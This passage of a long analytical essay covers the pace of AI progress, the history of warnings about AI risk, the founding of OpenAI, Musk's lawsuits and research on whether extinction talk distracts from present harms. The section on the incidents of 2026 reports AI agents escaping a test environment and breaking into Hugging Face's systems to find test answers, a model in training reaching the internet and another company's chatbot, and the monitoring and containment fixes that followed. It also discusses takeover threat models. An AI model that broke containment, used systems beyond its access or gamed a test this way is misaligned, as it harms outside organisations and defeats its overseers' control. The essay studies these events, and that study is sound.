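The best evidence on the speed of AI progress comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, including results from unreleased models, and published its findings on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the change.

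According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI but said this figure was very uncertain. By that estimate, Anthropic would have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before if it had not used AI, rather than 1.9 times.

This is far below the estimates of the company's staff, who said in informal polls that they were around 12 times as productive with the best internal model as without AI. METR gave these answers little weight, because people had replied with little thought and because speeding up one person's work doesn't speed up the whole company equally. An engineer who finishes the code in an hour may still have to wait days for an experiment to run. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised the sample size and framing of a survey in an earlier Anthropic report.

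METR's own figure has weaknesses too. Infobae notes that the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, where AI improves fastest, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a statement in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removal. He said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show others how to go faster. That is a sensible reason, but it leaves everyone else relying on METR's judgement. McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the research but thought it "hard to say exactly how much".

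METR's staff did not expect this result, which counts in METR's favour. Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

One increase in the pace of progress does not show that progress is advancing at an ever increasing rate. Anthropic's examples of the longest software tasks its models could handle go from four minutes in March 2024 to about an hour and a half a year later, and to 12 hours a year after that. This is a 22-fold increase followed by an eightfold one. These three models alone do not suggest that progress is accelerating, though they are too few to establish a slowdown. Anthropic says that over a longer period the doubling time for task length has fallen from about seven months to four.

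What happens next depends on which grows faster, the difficulty of finding improvements or AI's ability to find them, as in Bostrom's equation. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle in the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion. Hawking was right that AI would help to build better AI, but the evidence does not yet support his claim that it would "take off on its own", since people still choose the goals and judge the results.

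In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect human and organisational change to set the pace of AI's effects outside AI companies, even if progress inside them keeps speeding up. AI may find promising drugs much sooner, for example, but clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and colleagues don't regard such delays as fixed, and want researchers to work out how trials could safely go faster. They also criticise many AI company leaders and some of the industry's fiercest critics for the same mistake of expecting superintelligence to remove every obstacle. Lanier makes a similar complaint about his two camps.

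The lack of any large effect on output and employment so far supports their argument, but that argument is about effects that depend on people adopting AI. An agent could break into a company's computers whether or not the company had adopted it.

### The incidents of 2026

The claim that AI might escape control has a weak and a strong form. The weak form is that a system gets past limits its makers meant it to obey. The strong form adds that people cannot regain control. Systems that stayed within their limits as they became more capable would count against both.

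Events in 2026 confirmed the weak form. In July, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. According to Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026), the models were looking for the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Analyses cited in Fakti.bg's *Paul Christiano* (2026) put the number of agents at around 1,200, about 700 of which took part in the attack. The agents divided up the work and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards for the test because it expected the test environment to contain the models.

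IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026) reports that Anthropic later said Claude had taken a series of unintended actions against outside organisations, including on some US government websites, and that the White House directed AI companies to secure their systems. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* lists Google among the companies that have reported AI misbehaviour.

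In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its defences, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold after that. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) gives two reasons, the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that the upcoming Astra model might have critical hacking abilities.

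Then, on 20 September, an OpenAI research model in training got limited internet access from an environment that was supposed to have none. It used this access to reach another company's chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, resumed on 1 October, and now trains them without live internet access. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese site IT之家, describes a new central control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

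Nothing in 2026 confirmed the strong form of the claim, and the known harm was modest. Hugging Face suffered a break-in, other organisations had to deal with unwanted agents, and OpenAI accepted delays and extra costs. No deaths were reported, and in each case people stopped the agents. Paul Christiano, who thinks the danger is grave, told reporters in October that such events had caused "very small-scale harms" (BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*).

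### Two readings of the incidents

Many people see these incidents as early signs of the failure that Hawking described in 2015, when he wrote that the risk was competence, not malice. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. They were trying to do well in a test and used other people's computers as a means to that end. According to the introduction to Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, the attack went through nearly the same stages as an attempted takeover would. The main differences were that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and did not aim to take over completely. Those differences are large, but Christiano expects that more capable agents could do both.

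The incidents can also reasonably be seen as ordinary faults. OpenAI removed the safeguards on purpose and relied on a barrier with a hole in it, as Newport said when he called the affair negligence. Engineers found and closed the hole, and improved their monitoring. When OpenAI replayed the July incident with its new monitoring system, the alarm went off about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in September the system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began looking into it three minutes later.

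The September alert is better evidence than the replay, because the replay used an incident that everyone had already studied, which is easier to catch. But the September escape happened after two months of repairs. OpenAI had left a few connections open for routine purposes such as keeping records, and when it had its own agents probe these connections, the agents found weaknesses in almost every one.

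The two readings are compatible. A faulty barrier explains how the agents got out, but not why they went on to attack another company. Whoever left the barrier faulty is to blame for the attack, but those responsible for the agents should still want to know why it happened.

If the recent incidents come from ordinary faults, they should become rarer and less serious as engineers fix those faults, even as the models improve. If they are early signs of something worse, new kinds of incident should keep appearing and become harder to detect. A few months of disclosures, mostly by the companies themselves, are too little evidence to show which is true. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cautiously concludes that nobody should rely on isolation alone to contain highly capable models.

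### Christiano's and Hinton's warnings

In November 2026 two of the best-known AI researchers issued warnings much like those of 2014. Christiano, who had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September, said in Toronto on 9 November that there was a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He saw meaningful risk even in the next six to 12 months.

Christiano defined a takeover as AI systems pursuing goals of their own and deciding what happens on Earth, with anyone who tried to stop them as helpless as one person trying to stop the US military. He thought the chance of a takeover would be roughly even if people built AI in the fastest and easiest way. He hoped the actual chance was much lower, because he did not expect people to build it that way. He added that no model could supply a number and that any figure was a subjective opinion.

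His main reason for urgency was the automation of AI research. He said that AI had done more for mathematics in October than people had in the previous decade, and asked what would happen if the same happened in machine learning. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he was also cautious, because machine learning is messier than mathematics and depends more on scarce computing power. He put the chance of a sustained acceleration at about two-thirds, up from one-half two months earlier.

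Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, hosted the lectures. He had been telling people that machines might become smarter than humans within ten years. Freedom Bunker reports that after Christiano suggested it might take only 18 months, Hinton called the prospect "terrifying" and said he would tell European Union leaders about it that Friday in Dublin. Hinton puts the risk that AI escapes control and wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said in September that such a figure was "not grounded on science".

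Huang has a point, since neither Hinton nor Christiano has a way to calculate the risk. But a confident claim that the risk is tiny would have no better basis. The two warnings are also not independent evidence, because Hinton took the shorter timescale from Christiano.

Unlike Hawking and Musk, both men are experts on AI, and they could point to incidents that had already happened. Christiano also asked for more than Hawking or Musk did in 2014. He thinks developers should probably slow down now so that they can stop later if they must. His definition is clear enough that people could judge in November 2029 whether it has been met.

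The word "high" in Christiano's warning is vague, but in September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). A 15% chance of such a disaster is high, but the disaster will probably not happen. If 2029 ends without a takeover, many people will class Christiano's warning with Musk's as another false alarm.

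Three years without a takeover would be only weak evidence against Christiano's estimate of a 15% risk over that period. Suppose someone today thinks the three-year risk is equally likely to be 15% or 1%. The chance of three years without a takeover is 85% if the risk is 15%, and 99% if it is 1%. After those three years, this person should still give Christiano's figure a probability of 0.85 ÷ (0.85 + 0.99), or about 46%, down from 50%.

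## What the warnings brought about and whom they served

In 2015 Paul Christiano received one of 37 grants from a research programme that Elon Musk had funded. He now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, part of OpenAI, which Musk helped to start, also in 2015. Both the programme and OpenAI followed the warnings of 2014, but that doesn't mean the warnings caused them. We can credit or blame a warning for something only if we have reason to think it would have happened later, or not at all, without the warning.

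### The grants of 2015

Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in January 2015, after attending its conference on the future of AI (CSER, 2015). According to the institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, he said at the time that leading AI researchers were calling AI safety important and that he agreed with them. He therefore attributed the gift to that month's open letter rather than to his own fears, which he had been voicing for half a year.

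By July the institute had picked 37 projects from nearly 300 applications and planned to give them about $7 million. Christiano proposed to study a system that does what its human operator would have done if consulted. He wanted something between a machine that needs approval for every decision, which becomes slow and expensive, and one that pursues a goal with no oversight. He acknowledged the obvious risk that the system would predict its operator wrongly. Thomas Dietterich, then president of the main American AI society, planned to develop programs that detect situations unlike any they were designed for and ask people for help. Other grants paid for work on autonomous weapons, legal liability and the economy.

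About a fifth of the money, $1.5 million, went to a joint centre for Nick Bostrom's institute in Oxford and CSER in Cambridge. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) said this would make Bostrom's institute the largest in the world working on smarter-than-human machines. *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015) described one of the smallest grants, $49,310 for the group that has since run the big surveys of AI researchers. The grant helped to pay for one part-time researcher.

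The best evidence of what the programme changed is Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017). Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, had added $1,186,000 to Musk's money. By the time of its review, grant-holders had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and organised or attended 87 workshops. Its staff thought that nine promising projects would probably not have happened without the programme, and that four others were especially likely to help the field grow. But eight grants went to people in the effective altruism movement who might well have done similar work anyway, and some of the six policy projects might have gone ahead too.

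The staff had also become more worried that researchers would relabel their existing work as safety research. Many of the projects were small, with an average budget of about $60,000 a year, less than the staff expected one graduate student to cost.

Open Philanthropy found one fairly clear link between the open letter and public research funding. An official at the National Science Foundation, which funds much American research, contacted Stuart Russell partly because of the letter. Russell then argued for including language similar to the letter's in one of the foundation's calls for proposals. Open Philanthropy also suspected a link between the letter and a military research programme on AI that can explain its decisions, but had no specific evidence.

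These are a co-funder's judgements, and the Future of Life Institute's staff read them before publication. Still, the reviewers were modest about their own contribution and had low confidence in much of what they wrote about individual projects. Musk's gift very probably made a tiny field larger and more respectable sooner than it otherwise would have been, but it is much less clear that the field would have stayed tiny without him.

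The link to Hawking's warnings is weaker still. In October 2016 he spoke at the opening of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, where he repeated his view that AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity. The Leverhulme Trust, a British charity, had awarded the centre £10 million. His presence helped to publicise the centre, but the proposal for it came from CSER, which had existed since 2012, so people in Cambridge were already organising this kind of research before Hawking gave his BBC interview.

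Musk's 2015 gift also cannot explain everything the Future of Life Institute did later, such as its 2023 campaign for a pause. The institute's *Finances* lists more than 1,800 donations since 2015, including a very large one in 2021 from the programmer Vitalik Buterin. The institute says it takes no money from the big technology companies.

### The effect on public opinion

The warnings had a more visible effect on what people said about AI. Neri and Cozman (2020), in *The role of experts in the public perception of risk*, studied Twitter posts from 2007 to 2018. They used the theory of social amplification of risk, in which people's sense of a danger depends on who passes on news of it and how, as well as on the harm it has done. They found that Twitter users mostly associated the risk of AI with existential risk, and that this association became popular after the last quarter of 2014. They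 attributed this association to experts who took public positions, since no disaster had occurred.

The date fits their warnings, since Musk talked of summoning the demon in October 2014 and the BBC published Hawking's remark in December. But Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had come out that summer, and concern about losing control of AI had been rising in The New York Times for years, so the two men were probably amplifying a worry already spreading. Neri and Cozman did not reconstruct how the worry passed from one user to another, which would have been the best way to tell. Twitter users are also not typical of the public, and Hawking and Musk, if they count as the experts who moved opinion, were experts in subjects other than AI.

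### Why OpenAI's founders wanted to build AI

Court cases have made public many of the emails that led to OpenAI. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them, and one of the earliest is from Sam Altman to Musk, dated 25 May 2015. Altman wrote that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and he thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", named after the American project that built the atomic bomb. Musk answered that it was probably worth a conversation.

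A month later Altman proposed that the new laboratory create the first general AI, use it to give individuals more power, and treat safety as "a first-class requirement". Musk agreed. They had also discussed a public letter on regulation, which Altman wanted to hold back until the laboratory was under way.

When the others were thinking of announcing $100 million, Musk told them that the figure would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. He proposed $1 billion and promised to cover whatever others did not provide. In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) announced pledges totalling that amount from Musk, Altman and other backers, though it expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years. It described itself as a non-profit with no need to make money, and wrote that human-level AI could greatly benefit society or greatly damage it "if built or used incorrectly".

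*OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduces OpenAI's announcement as saying that AI should be as broadly and evenly distributed "as is possible safely". The version now on OpenAI's website omits "safely". The difference is small, but some people already doubted that wide distribution was safe. In January 2016 a correspondent whose name is redacted in the court documents warned Musk that giving away AI research might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied to Musk that the company should become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI. He wrote that the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", and Musk answered "Yup".

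In private, Musk worried most about DeepMind, the laboratory Google had bought. He wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if the laboratory won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". That April he told an assistant that he and others had created OpenAI because AI's power should be widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person.

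In 2014, Hawking and his co-authors distinguished between who controls AI and whether anyone can control it. OpenAI's founders mentioned both problems, but a rival laboratory mainly addresses the first, since it might stop Google from having the only powerful AI. It doesn't by itself make such a system controllable, and competition leaves both laboratories less time to learn how to control one.

OpenAI is the clearest case of the alarm leading to something important, and the result was more AI development rather than less. Altman proposed it and had his own reasons. But Musk supplied money, fame and recruiting help, offering to call anyone who hesitated to join, and the emails leave little doubt that he acted out of the fear he had been expressing in public.

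### Musk from OpenAI to xAI

By 2017 OpenAI's leaders had decided they would need billions of dollars for computing, far more than they could expect from donations. They and Musk discussed creating a for-profit company but disagreed over who would run it. According to OpenAI (2024), Musk demanded most of the shares, absolute control and the post of chief executive. In his own email of 13 September 2017 he was a little milder, writing that he would "unequivocally have initial control" but that this would change quickly. He expected to end up with about a quarter of the influence on a board of 16.

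Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another founder, were not reassured. A week later they wrote to Musk that OpenAI existed to prevent a dictatorship based on artificial general intelligence, and that Musk feared DeepMind's head would create one. They argued that it was therefore a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk "could become a dictator" if he chose. Musk replied that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying.

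In January 2018 Musk told them that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google", and suggested greatly expanding OpenAI, Tesla's AI work, or both. He resigned as co-chair in February but continued his warnings. In a documentary that April, he said that whoever developed a godlike superintelligence might seize control of everything and rule for ever as "an immortal dictator" (Fortune, 2018). Sutskever and Brockman had told him something similar.

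OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019. By its own account, reported by Fortune (2024), it had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors as a non-profit, far short of $1 billion. In March 2023 Musk started a competitor, xAI, and signed the Future of Life Institute's letter supporting a six-month pause on the most powerful systems. xAI is now part of SpaceX, whose head backed an industry-wide slowdown in October 2026.

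Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of breaking its promise to remain a non-profit. He wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and to order up to $134 billion in damages, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026). Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* gives the figure as $150 billion. On 18 May 2026 a jury in Oakland, California, took less than two hours to find unanimously that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims. The law gave him three years to sue over breach of a charitable trust and two years over unjust enrichment. He argued that he had not understood the full extent of OpenAI's change until 2023. OpenAI answered that someone so closely involved in its early years should have known much sooner.

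The jury never considered whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal. In June another judge dismissed xAI's separate trade-secrets suit against OpenAI, finding that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to take the secrets (South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026)).

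### Fear, self-interest or both

Steven Pinker said in 2018 that if Musk really took the threat seriously, he would stop building self-driving cars (Fortune, 2018). Musk replied that Pinker was confusing narrow AI, such as a car's, with general AI, which has vastly more computing power and an open-ended goal. The reply was sound at the time, but Musk could no longer defend himself this way after 2023, when he founded a company to build general AI.

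The emails are good evidence that Musk's fear was real. He expressed it in private, to people he had no need to impress with it, and he gave money to a non-profit in which he could own no shares. He had also begun to warn people well before he had his own AI laboratory to promote. The parties to a lawsuit chose many of these emails, and parts are blacked out, so they may give a one-sided picture of the quarrel. But OpenAI, which had good reason to publish messages that embarrassed Musk, had no obvious reason to publish ones that made him look sincere.

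There is also good evidence of self-interest. A pause in 2023 would have held back OpenAI while xAI was still hiring. After the verdict, OpenAI's lawyer told reporters that the suit was "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". But this advantage does not prove a motive. Most of the 31,000 people who signed the pause letter had no AI company that stood to gain, and the pause would have applied to xAI too if the company had caught up.

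The two motives together explain Musk's conduct better than either does alone. If he had only feared AI, he would have been glad to share control in 2017, and he would hardly have spent tens of millions of dollars on a charity if he had cared only about profit. He seems to have believed both that AI was extremely dangerous and that it would be safer in his hands than in anyone else's. Altman applied the same reasoning to Google in his first email. Anyone who believes this has a reason to join the race to build AI even if he thinks nobody should be in it, and his rivals can reason the same way about him.

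Without the fears of 2015, the race would probably have started later and with different companies in front, since OpenAI released ChatGPT and former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic. But the warnings did not start the race on their own. Google had bought DeepMind before Musk said anything in public, and it would have gone on developing AI without a rival in San Francisco.

Hawking had no AI company. He was already famous, and by the time he died in March 2018 he had gained little from his warnings except more attention.

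### The charge of hype and distraction

Some critics think the warnings served the AI industry, whatever the speakers intended. They say talk of extinction advertises AI by making it sound immensely powerful. A separate accusation, which needs different evidence, is that such talk draws attention away from harm AI is already doing.

The historian Lee Vinsel made a general version of the first accusation in 2021, coining the word "criti-hype" for criticism that relies on hype and adds to it. Such a critic accepts a company's boasts about its product and only predicts that the result will be terrible instead of wonderful. In a 2024 article, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres went further, arguing that dreams of an AI utopia and fears of an AI apocalypse come from the same group of ideologies, and that both encourage people to build systems too general for anyone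 to test properly. Lanier had likewise accused both camps of sharing a myth.

Gebru has also made the second accusation. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reports that she regards talk of existential threats as a diversion by the same people who invest heavily in AI companies. A writer for The Wire Science explained that this might suit them because warning of a hypothetical danger requires far less sacrifice than dealing with the harm their products already cause. According to *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editors of *Nature*, the editors told people in 2023 to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Even Max Tegmark, when announcing the grants of 2015, said that the trouble with the *Terminator* scenario was that it distracted people from the real issues posed by future AI.

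Swoboda and colleagues set out the distraction argument in steps and reject most of them. They accept that investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to 2023, but think ChatGPT caused both the investment and the alarm. They note that executives dominated debates about technology long before anyone talked of AI extinction, and that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products. As for lawmakers, in 2024 California's governor signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. These examples are easy to check, though Swoboda and colleagues are not neutral, since one of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.

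The founding of OpenAI is evidence that talk of existential risk has increased hype and investment, though they write that there is no such evidence. Fear of what Google might do with AI helped to bring about a promise of $1 billion to build more AI. One case does not show that fear usually attracts investment, but the critics are right that it can.

Yampolskiy makes the opposite accusation, arguing that AI researchers and executives have an obvious interest in denying the danger because admitting it could bring regulation, delays or a ban. Both accounts are plausible. Jensen Huang of Nvidia dismisses high estimates of the risk, while the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic say that it is serious. Since commercial interest could explain either position, it can't show whether the danger is real. The San Francisco suit also counts against the view that such warnings are merely good advertising, since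 the non-profits are using the leaders' own words as evidence.

### A test of distraction

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of the distraction argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

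One group of participants read five headlines, each with an opening paragraph, about AI as an existential threat. A second group read five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of The New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in writing quality. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

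If existential headlines distract people, those who read them should rate present harms lower than the control group does. The table shows the difference between the two groups in points on the rating scale. The last column shows how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, adjusted for the many hypotheses the researchers tested. By convention, a value under 0.05 counts as significant.

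| What participants rated | Experiment and scale | Difference | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First, 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | First, 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Second, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
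| | Third, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | Second, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The existential headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm. Of the seven results on present harms, only the 0.42-point fall in their expected impact suggests distraction, and it narrowly misses significance. The fall did not recur in the larger third experiment, where the figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so any distraction there was probably small. The second experiment included Britons and asked each person to rate one statement of each kind rather than all of them, which might explain its different result. In the third experiment, participants in every group thought AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

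This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, that readers who start to worry about extinction stop worrying about bias. But the participants read only five headlines and answered straight away. Someone who has read such headlines every week since 2014 might react differently, and by 2024 the control group had presumably seen many of them too.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaign and policy groups, argue that talk of extinction has never produced sustained public action, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, talk of extinction is probably also a poor way to distract the public.

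Survey experiments also can't show how the warnings affect funding and laws. A person can worry about two dangers at once, but if a parliamentary committee spends four of its ten days of AI hearings on extinction, it has only six left for everything else, even if every member still cares about bias. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise AI, makes the same reservation about funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Swoboda and colleagues note that organisations working on AI ethics still receive funding, but they might have received more if donors had never heard of superintelligence. To find out, someone would have to compare budgets and hearings in places where the alarm was prominent with those in similar places where it was not.
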